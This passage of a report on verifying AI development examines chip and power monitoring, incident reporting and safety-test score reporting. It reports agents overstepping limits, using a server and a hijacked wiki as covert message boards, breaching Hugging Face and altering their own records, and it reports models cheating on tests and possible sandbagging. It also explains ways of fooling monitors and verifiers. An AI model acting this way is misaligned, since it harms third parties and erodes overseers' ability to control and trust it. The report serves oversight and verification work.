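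In 2023, Shavit also proposed a way to monitor chips. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights held in its memory, and the developer would keep a record of its training runs. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and ask the developer to show which declared run had produced each fingerprint. Governments would also track chip sales, so that a developer couldn't build a large cluster from chips that inspectors didn't know about.

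*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) builds on this with "compute accounting". A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, verifiers check it, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. In the 120-day example, a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 15 days, so the developer would have to account for at least 53 of the 67 unexplained days to rule one out.

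*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that compute accounting also makes fake records harder to produce. If the verifier knows how many chip-hours went into a declared run, the developer can use at most that much computing power to create a convincing fake. But repeating part of a run requires a data centre that both sides trust, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order".

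### Recognizing training from power use

A chip's physical activity may also show what kind of work it is doing, which could help a verifier determine whether the cluster was training another model during the 67 unexplained days. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested this in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, using readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power and memory use. Their software distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and other work with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 43% against one kind of disguised training. The verifier would also have to trust readings from hardware the developer controls.

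A verifier can avoid relying on the developer's data by measuring electricity with its own sensor. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 other programs. The method separated training from inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. An improved version caught at least 99% of disguised training for three of the four disguises tested. The disguises reduced the chip's training speed by 28% to 69%.

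*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a different method that needs no examples of forbidden work. The verifier records the chip's supply current during each declared task, then looks for activity that doesn't match. In a test on one H200, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a 20,000-chip cluster with a monitor on every chip would produce about 55,000 false alarms a day. A verifier would therefore have to combine evidence from many chips before investigating.

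The operator can also undermine the reference recordings through selection, because it runs the tasks that the verifier records. When the recordings omitted a declared task, the monitor raised an alarm nearly every time the chip ran that task, so the verifier would notice the omission. But if the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the monitor could learn to accept training. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm level, detection of one form of hidden training fell to zero.

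A verifier can test a monitor by running known training and checking whether the alarm goes off. This test exposed one faulty monitor, which flagged only 0.17% of known training. It would not have exposed another, whose alarm level the operator had corrupted, because that monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training while missing disguised training. The verifier therefore also has to make sure that nothing undeclared runs during the recording.

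Fitting a sensor to every chip may not be practical, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies the use of one power meter for a whole facility. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. This makes the facility's power use rise and fall in a rhythm that inference usually lacks. The paper's software looks for this rhythm and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down.

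In simulations, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Many billing meters record use only every 15 minutes, so their records would not show the rhythm.

Even at a 1% false-alarm rate, testing every five-minute period would produce about three false alarms a day at an innocent facility, because a day has 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence over a day and set a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for the whole run. The most effective disguise they tried concealed training in 73% of five-minute periods, but the combined test caught 87% of such runs within a day. In small training experiments, disguises of this type required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

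The results are promising, but the power data came from a model of a data centre, not a real one. The meter detects a rhythm, which other repetitive work can also produce, and it doesn't count operations. If the developer had declared that the cluster only served customers during the 67 days, the meter could show that this was probably false. But if the developer had declared some training, the meter wouldn't show whether it had understated the amount.

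*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores a method in which the verifier sends a chip calculations of known difficulty and times the chip's answers. This doesn't require a power meter. Delays can indicate that the chip is busy with other work, though not necessarily what that work is.

Few of these methods are ready for widespread use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compared proposed ways of monitoring AI computing and found that most of those best suited to enforcing an international treaty still need research or are speculative. The methods that governments could deploy now would be of limited use for enforcing a treaty.

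### Checking what leaves the data centre

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring a data centre's connections to the outside world. A device would compute a short digital fingerprint of all the data going in or out and send only the fingerprints to the verifier, while the developer would keep the data. The verifier could later pick fingerprints at random and have the developer send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check whether the declared work produced that data.

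If the developer had misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The researchers have not built the device, but they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts. The estimate excludes the secure facility and the developer's cost of storing the data.

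The device would make it harder for a developer to get an undeclared model out of the data centre unnoticed, but would not stop the developer from training one. With 4×10¹¹ parameters at two bytes each, the example model would take up about 800 gigabytes. A verifier could therefore check every unusually large outgoing transfer, in addition to its random sample. But if the developer used the undeclared model only inside the data centre, for example to generate training data for a declared one, the undeclared model's weights would never have to leave.

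## Checking incident reports

An AI agent's misbehaviour, unlike a training run, may leave no trace outside the developer's systems. A verifier who receives a list of incidents therefore has to find out how incidents get onto the list and estimate how many are missing from it.

### From event to report

Outsiders learn of an incident only if someone notices it, a record of it survives, staff judge it serious, they tell people who can act on it, and the company discloses it. Noticing an incident depends mostly on monitoring. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had software monitoring the written reasoning of many of its models in training, but did not run it on the ExploitGym tests in which the attack began. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents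 breached Hugging Face.

Monitors can also fail while they are running. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes an exercise in which a METR researcher inside Anthropic played a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. A verifier could repeat such an exercise to estimate what share of incidents a developer notices.

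The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, warns that records may also be lost or overwritten before the developer learns what happened. Staff then have to recognize what they saw as an incident. If an agent gets around a network block, an engineer may treat this as a fault in the test, fix the fault and file no report. Another engineer may tell a manager who doesn't pass it on. Finally, the company may decide that no law requires it to disclose the incident.

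A careful company can look worse than a careless one because it notices more of its incidents. Suppose one developer has 200 incidents in a year and notices 10% of them, while another has 60 and notices 70%. If both report everything they notice, the first reports 20 and the second 42.

Comparisons over time have the same problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar hacks by their own models in the weeks after the attack. The monthly number of disclosures would rise that summer, perhaps partly because companies were looking harder. A verifier can reduce this problem by having the developer run the same monitor over old and new logs. OpenAI did this for a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, and found that unauthorized communication between agents had increased as training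 went on.

### The warning signs of May 2026

OpenAI's staff noticed part of the problem about eight weeks before the company disclosed it. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training began using an internal software server as a message board on 12 May, leaving notes there for one another. By 26 May, they had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents going online without permission.

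On 27 June, a security tool detected scanning on the research network. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The server failed on 4 July, and the next day responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the routes it knew about, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face followed within days.

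On 5 July, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the message board existed, or understand why agents' messages to one another mattered. A team at OpenAI had seen the board in May, and responders had identified it eight days earlier, but this information had not reached the people who decided whether testing should resume.

Metz and Stone reported in Bloomberg that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the open internet. One team did know then, but a verifier needs to know who knew what. OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ slightly on how to judge the delay. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that the early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the shorter public post that they "should have".

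METR had agreed not to assess OpenAI's own investigation, so its report doesn't establish why the warning went no further. A verifier with a broader remit could ask for the team's messages and tickets from May and interview the recipients. OpenAI has since introduced clearer rules on when staff must raise a concern and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A verifier can check whether responders follow this rule by sampling these alerts, comparing the time of each alert with the time of any pause, and rereading the logs for alerts that staff dismissed as false.

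### What counts as reportable, and how fast

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve actual harm: death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights; death or injury after a developer loses control of a model; and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs during a test designed to elicit it.

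New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition with a shorter deadline. In Europe, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Article 73 sets separate duties for high-risk AI systems, as the European Commission (2025) explains in draft guidance. The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for Article 55 reports. According to the law firm BCLP, a developer has 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says the Code also requires developers to look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases as well as in their own logs.

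| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate rule for imminent danger |
| Updates | Optional | Optional | Every 4 weeks, with a final report within 60 days of resolution |

California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours can also start when the developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, according to the New York State Legislature's text. That wording makes it harder for a company to delay the deadline by putting off a formal decision. But neither law specifies whether a company "discovers" or "learns" something when one team sees it or only when its leaders do. A verifier should therefore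 ask when anyone at the company first noticed the incident, as well as the official discovery date.

A deputy director of California's emergency office told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" in the state's law, Mission Local reports. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the law's deception category could have applied. Five days after the hearing, METR received the fuller transcripts, which showed that agents had altered parts of their own records. It is debatable whether this demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, but the state had given its view before that evidence was available. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

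Europe's rules have gaps too. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. OpenAI never released the model behind most of the attack, though the agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol used a version of a commercial model.

A reporting deadline can be hard to apply to an incident with no clear victim. In spring 2026, for example, OpenAI agents took over DseWiki, a dormant German website for programmers, and used it to pass messages for about two months. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the agents stole nothing and that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so it is unclear which deadline applied. OpenAI's leaders knew about the takeover for weeks before the company confirmed it on 5 September. The European Commission has received a report on the takeover but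 would not say when it received it.

The state systems will also give outsiders little to check. Both California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records laws. California will publish anonymized totals every year from 2027, and New York from 2028. A total of zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that nobody noticed, or that the incidents fell outside the definition.

### METR's 44 incidents

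METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR began the list for its pilot report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The incidents came from METR's own tests (18), public documents (24) and companies that shared them anonymously (2).

Each source had a different selection rule. METR's testers found more than 100 solutions they judged to be cheating, and picked the 18 most interesting after a quick review. For the public cases, an AI agent searched documents, and METR kept every individual incident with enough detail. The companies chose which private cases to share. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

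Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. These counts depend on how much each company publishes about its incidents, so they can't be used to compare how often the companies' models misbehave. Google and Meta have no incidents on the list, but their models may have misbehaved too.

The list proves that agents sometimes exceed their instructions and deceive someone. They did both in 25 of the 44 incidents, and in 5 they took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. But METR picked the most interesting of its own cases, so 25 out of 44 isn't an estimate of how often misbehaving agents are deceptive.

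METR also found no case among the 44 incidents in which an agent took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from logs. This doesn't show that such cases are rare, because an incident in which an agent successfully erased the evidence would be among the least likely to be in the sample. If the 44 incidents had been a random sample, finding no such cases would have shown with 95% confidence that they make up no more than about 6.6% of all incidents. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

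METR can calculate how often agents cheat in its own tests because it knows how many runs it made. Its progress report gives the share of apparently successful runs on long tasks in which the agent had cheated. The rate may be different for agents doing ordinary office work.

### Estimating how many incidents are missing

A verifier with two lists of incidents can use capture–recapture, a method ecologists developed to count animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. For incidents, being on the first list serves as the mark.

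Suppose a developer's list has 40 incidents and an outside list has 30, with 12 on both. Together they name 58 different incidents. The developer's list includes 12 of the 30 on the outside list, or 40%. If it also includes 40% of all incidents, the total is 40 / 0.4 = 100, and 42 incidents are on neither list. In general, with n₁ and n₂ incidents on the two lists and m on both:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

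This formula tends to give slightly too high a figure when the overlap is small. Chapman's correction adjusts for that:

N ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 41 × 31 / 13 − 1 ≈ 97

The approximate 95% interval runs from 65 to 129, so the lists could be missing between 7 and 71 incidents. This range depends on the assumption that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other, which is probably false for AI incidents. For example, an agent that crashes a public website is likely to attract the attention of both its developer and outsiders. In the next example, the true total is 200.

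| Incidents | Total | On the developer's list | On the outside list | On both, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 40 | 24 (60%) | 18 (45%) | 10.8 |
| Quiet | 160 | 16 (10%) | 12 (7.5%) | 1.2 |
| All | 200 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The verifier again sees lists of 40 and 30 incidents with 12 in common and estimates a total of about 100, but the true number is 200. Independent lists would share only about 6 incidents (40 × 30 / 200). These share 12 because conspicuous incidents are more likely to appear on both, which makes the developer's list seem more complete than it is. A verifier that suspects this pattern should treat the estimate as a likely minimum.

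The same error occurs if the developer adds incidents after reading about them in the press or seeing the outside list. The estimate can also be too high. If the verifier fails to match 3 of the 12 shared incidents, the overlap falls to 9 and the simple formula gives 133.

Matching incidents is difficult even for a famous case. The OECD's public incident monitor, which uses AI to write summaries, has several entries for the takeover of DseWiki. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates it to May 2023. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines it with the attack on Hugging Face. A program that matched incidents by date would count the takeover more than once and fail to match it to a list that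 gives the right year.

### What a third list adds

With a third list, the verifier can check whether the first two favour the same cases. Suppose the third list catches half of the conspicuous incidents in the example and a tenth of the quiet ones. Rounded to whole incidents, the verifier would expect to see:

| Lists that include the incident | Incidents |
|---|---|
| All three | 6 |
| First and second only | 6 |
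| First and third only | 8 |
| Second and third only | 5 |
| First only | 20 |
| Second only | 13 |
| Third only | 18 |

The first list includes 14 of the 37 incidents on the third list (38%), but 6 of the 11 incidents on both the second and third (55%). If the lists were independent, these shares would be about equal. The difference suggests that the lists tend to include the same incidents, although with only 11 incidents in the second comparison, it could be due to chance.

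The verifier can then allow for this link in its estimate. It has to assume that the first two lists are as strongly linked among incidents missing from the third list as among those on it. The number missing from all three is then:

(6 × 20 × 13 × 18) / (6 × 8 × 5) = 117

Adding the 76 known incidents gives an estimated total of 193, much closer to the true 200. But the estimate would have been 160 if just one of the six incidents on all three lists had been missing from the third. Adding lists also can't account for incidents that nobody could have noticed.

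### Who else might have a list

The people and companies that agents affect are often the best source for checking an incident report. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests. The two companies then matched their evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face's investigators had also seen the address of OpenAI's server and the same storage account. Matching on shared details like these is much safer than matching on a date or a description.

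A moderator of DseWiki noticed the agents' posts in June and began deleting them, SiliconANGLE reports. This did not bring the case to public attention. In late August, researchers including Sydney Von Arx of the nonprofit Nightingale found more than 15,000 edits while searching the internet for signs of unauthorized agents, according to Reuters. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers then found more affected websites. Such searches can find only what agents left in public, so they would miss an incident inside a developer's network.

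Cloud providers can supply records of network traffic and account use, but the providers may not notice anything wrong. During the attack, an agent took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service, without breaching Modal's own platform. In its report, OpenAI also withheld the name of the service where agents stored files, so an outside verifier can't ask that company for its records.

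Users can report what they see. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study of more than 180,000 transcripts that people had posted on X. The study found 698 credible cases of scheming or similar behaviour, about 0.4% of the transcripts. People are more likely to post a strange conversation than a dull one, so that share may not hold for conversations in general. Over the six months of the study, the number of cases grew 4.9-fold, while online discussion of scheming grew 1.7-fold. The increase therefore probably reflects more than extra attention, though some of it may come from people using agents more.

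Employees may know of incidents for which there is no other evidence. California's law protects whistleblowers, but New York's final version omits this protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Members of the public can report incidents to either state. Government testers can add cases from their own trials and, because they know how many runs they made, calculate the rate of incidents per run.

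### Incidents per hour of agent work

A count of incidents is hard to interpret without a measure of how much the agents worked. One possible measure is agent-hours, where an agent-hour is one agent running for one hour. If a developer has 12 incidents in 2 million agent-hours and then 18 in 6 million, the count has risen by half, but the rate has fallen from 6 to 3 per million. NHTSA made Cruise report its mileage for the same reason. The developer also supplies the hours, so the verifier should compare them with the records of the program that launches agents.

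A single incident rate can still mislead, because some work is far riskier than other work. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses in production. Suppose agents cause 100 incidents per million hours in tests without these protections and 1 per million hours in all other work. If the unprotected tests make up 1% of the hours, the overall rate is about 2 per million. If their share doubles to 2%, the overall rate rises to about 3 per million, even though the models are the same.

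Incident rates can also depend on the kind of task. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack made up 22% of the test's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A verifier should therefore ask for separate incident rates for tests, ordinary use, and tasks that may be impossible.

### Voluntary and confidential reporting

Developers can have good reasons not to publish an incident immediately, such as protecting trade secrets or keeping details from attackers. On 6 July, for example, OpenAI privately told the maker of its server software about one flaw. Reports can also lead to lawsuits. To ease this worry, the EU's Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

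If reporting is voluntary, the developer decides what belongs in each report. OpenAI confirmed the DseWiki takeover only after Reuters had reported it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). A spokesperson told Reuters that the takeover was unrelated to Hugging Face, so a report on the Hugging Face attack would not have included it. That may be a fair scope for the report, but it left readers unaware of a closely similar case. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI also said that the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behaviour. It has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

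Aviation combines compulsory and confidential reporting. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others report close calls to it, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Airlines must still report accidents to a separate federal investigator. NASA warns that its counts can't show how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to report.

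An AI version of aviation's reporting system would face two extra problems. Even with names removed, readers might easily guess which developer an unusual incident involved, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with many thousands of pilots. Most AI incident reports also come from companies, whereas aviation's system takes reports directly from individuals. Engineers at an AI developer would need a way to report a close call without asking their employer, and protection if the employer found out. With both, the team that saw OpenAI's agents online in May could have told an outsider before its own leaders understood the problem.

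## Checking safety test results

A verifier can often repeat a safety test, unlike an incident. But the developer decides which version of a model to test, how to test it and which results to report, so even an accurate score can misrepresent what the model can do.

### What to ask about a score

| Question | Why it matters | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer test the version now in use? | Later training or new safeguards can change the result | Identifiers of the tested and released checkpoints |
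| Which tests did it run but not report? | It may have dropped the bad results | The log of the program that launches tests |
| How many attempts did it make? | The best of many scores is partly luck | Scores from every run |
| How hard did the testers try to bring out the ability? | Poor prompts or tools make a model look weaker | Prompts, tools, spending limits and the best score anyone at the company achieved |
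| Who graded the answers, and by what rules? | Different rules can give very different scores | Raw answers and the grading instructions |

The model version can change even during an evaluation. In November 2025, METR spent two weeks evaluating OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and a later one on 7 November. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR that the later checkpoint was final. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR had a draft report ready on 14 November.

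The same evaluation shows how much the testers' tools matter. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which the model succeeds half the time. With METR's own scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), the time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. METR estimated it at less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold on a slightly different set of tasks.

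Grading made an even larger difference when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating runs as failures, 71 hours when METR discarded them, and more than 270 hours when METR counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. Cheating fails the set task but may also be evidence of hacking skill, so a verifier may want the results under more than one grading rule.

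A verifier can look for unreported tests by tracing jobs from the launch program's log to the developer's report, and by comparing that report with the one for the previous model. If only 26 of the previous report's 30 tests appear in the new one, the verifier can ask what happened to the other four.

### The best of ten runs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get different scores on the same test. Suppose its scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the developer runs the test k times and reports the highest score. On average, that score will be too high by:

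2 × k ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ᵏ⁻¹ dx

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ is the probability of a value below x.

| Runs | Average excess of the highest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 4.0 points |
| 50 | 4.5 points |

If a developer runs a test ten times and reports only the highest score, a model whose true average is 80% will typically have a reported score of about 83%, assuming single-run scores have a standard deviation of about 2 points. That score comes from a real run, so it will match the run's log. If the verifier gets all ten scores, it can use their average, which has a standard deviation of only 0.6 points.

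### When a low score is the good result

A developer may want high scores on tests of coding or science but low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, where a high score could delay a release or require expensive safeguards. Reporting only the lowest score from ten runs would make the model look about 3 points less capable than it is.

Choosing which run to report matters most when a model's average score is near a threshold. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, gives the example of a laboratory test on which a score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill. If a model's true average is 63%, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, a single run has a 7% chance of scoring below 60%. The chance that at least one of ten runs does so is 50%.

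Even an accurately reported average success rate can understate the danger, because an attacker can try more than once. If a model completes a harmful task in 10% of attempts, it has a 65% chance of completing it at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The average is the right measure for an attacker with one chance, but the chance of at least one success is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying and recognize a success. A verifier needs the result of every attempt to calculate both.

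A developer can also get a low score by testing only with safeguards switched on. McCaslin and colleagues point out that the model then looks less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside testers in biology and cybersecurity versions with and without safety measures. The difference between the two scores shows how much the safeguards lower the result.

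The model itself might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR looked for signs of this in 81 transcripts of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that included its written reasoning. METR's staff read 30 of them and ran an AI monitor over the other 51. The monitor flagged seven, all false alarms. It had caught 79% of the artificial examples in an earlier test, so it could have missed some cases. METR thought sandbagging unlikely but called its evidence weak, partly because such a model could probably detect that METR was testing it.

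### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute over choosing which results to publish concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. It found that some developers had tested many unreleased variants on the site, and that the scores of variants they didn't release stayed private. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models, plus 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025.

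How much a developer gains from this is less certain. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but report it as about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that Singh and colleagues chose the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. The objection is fair, because a gain of 100 points from 10 variants would require a standard deviation of 65 points, while a gain of 50 from 20 would require only 27. LMArena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new visitors vote.

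Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model to the site. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four models ranked between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. But a developer that publishes only the higher score benefits from that noise. When the researchers submitted two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

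LMArena argues that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is useful. But choosing the variant with the highest score can both find a better model and overstate how good it is. Suppose the true quality of ten variants varies with a standard deviation of 3 points, and noise adds a standard deviation of 2. The highest score will be about 5.5 points above the variants' average. True quality accounts for 9/13 of the variance, so about 3.8 of those points are real and the other 1.7 are luck.

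In its first response, LMArena stressed that it published a score only for the model a developer released. The programmer Simon Willison objected that the response missed the most interesting problem, which was that developers could test dozens of models and quietly drop all but the best. The public also lost the information in the unpublished scores.

Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently and limit how many variants a developer could test at once, perhaps to three. If a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena planned instead to mark the released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes after release. Those votes would correct the released model's score but wouldn't show how the other variants did. Both sides had a stake in the outcome, since LMArena runs the site and several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose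 models compete on it.

### How often published scores are too high

Other evidence suggests that developers seldom inflate their scores by much. Epoch AI, a research group, compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with scores from its own runs. It studied eight models, each from a different company, released between 2023 and 2025. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation was rare.

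The comparison could have missed a modest bias, however. Epoch's scores had standard errors of 2 to 3 points, so a published score had to differ by about 4 to 6 points to count as significant. In the earlier example, reporting the best of ten runs would add only 3 points. Seven of the eight published scores came from the developers (Mistral's came from a third party). Six of those seven were higher than Epoch's, and the seven averaged 1.1 points higher. Chance or a difference in settings could easily explain that.

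*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared how capable models appeared on benchmarks for which leading developers publish scores with how capable they appeared on other benchmarks. If developers were training for the first group or choosing those benchmarks selectively, their models should have looked better on them. The difference was not statistically significant.

Both studies are reassuring about benchmarks where developers want high scores and outsiders can check the results. They provide much less evidence about tests of dangerous abilities, where developers would prefer low scores and often keep the questions private.

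Nobody can make a comparison like Epoch's for most results, because only one party has published a score. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) covers more than 100,000 published results. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, all the results came from one party. Where more than one organization had published a score on the same measure, the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 comparisons. Some of these differences will be due to chance, which the 5% threshold doesn't account for, and others to different settings.

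Developers rarely publish their test settings. Reuel and colleagues found 180 cases in which both the developer and an outsider had published results. The developers gave none of the basic details needed to repeat the test, such as how much randomness the model used in choosing words, while the outsiders gave 16.6% of them on average.

### Why a full refit can miss selection

Chou and colleagues warn that a model a developer picked from many can pass even an audit of its code and training data. Suppose a developer trains 500 versions of a model that screens loan applicants, all about equally accurate, and submits the one whose results it likes best. The verifier retrains that version from the developer's code and gets exactly the same model. The verifier has then confirmed where the model came from, but has learned nothing about the 499 versions the developer rejected.

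Chou and colleagues call this soft manipulation. In hard manipulation, the developer edits a model's internal numbers after training.

| What the verifier gets | Edited model | Model picked from many |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and outputs | Passes | Passes |
| Also the ability to query the model | Passes | Passes |
| Also the training data and code | Caught | Passes |
| Also a plan registered in advance | Caught | Caught |

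Researchers measured how much a developer could gain by choosing among similarly accurate models. They trained about 2,400 to 2,800 models on each of four public datasets covering credit, income and reoffending. They chose a reference model as an honest analyst would, then looked for others with error within 1% of the reference model's. Depending on the dataset, at least one of these models reversed the reference model's decision for 5% to 48% of people. The range fell to 3% to 35% when the models also had to do well on several other measures, including fairness between groups. A developer would need different models to reverse different people's decisions, so it couldn't reverse them all at once.

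The choice of model can also change an overall result, which is closer to what a safety test reports. In another experiment, climate change accounted for 32% of the risk of extreme wildfire growth in California under the reference model. By choosing among models of nearly equal accuracy, Chou and colleagues could get any result from −11% to 48%. With the additional accuracy checks, the range was 1% to 32%.

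Advance registration makes cherry-picking visible because the developer has to file its plan before seeing any results. The plan lists the versions it will train, the data it will use and the rule for choosing among them. A verifier can then check that the submitted model is on the list and that the rule selects it. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards for high-stakes models in fields such as insurance, hiring and forensic science, and found no field that required such a plan.

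A developer could still defeat registration by secretly trying several plans and then registering the one that produced its favourite model. The verifier could make this harder by choosing the random seeds for training after the developer registers its plan. Registration is also awkward for products that change constantly. For these, Chou and colleagues recommend that developers keep dated versions so that a verifier can examine the one in use when a disputed decision was made.

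The experiments used models that make predictions from tables of data, so the percentages don't apply to language models. But a developer can pick among checkpoints, prompts and graders in the same way when testing a language model. For a safety test, the registered plan could name the checkpoint, the prompts, the number of runs, the grading rules and the score that would count as dangerous.

### Mistakes hidden in the test settings

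Testing software can also produce a misleading score by accident. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, tested two small open models on five safety benchmarks, using 200 questions from each. They edited the questions to see whether the models' answers changed when they should and stayed the same otherwise. They also recorded the faults they found in their own software.

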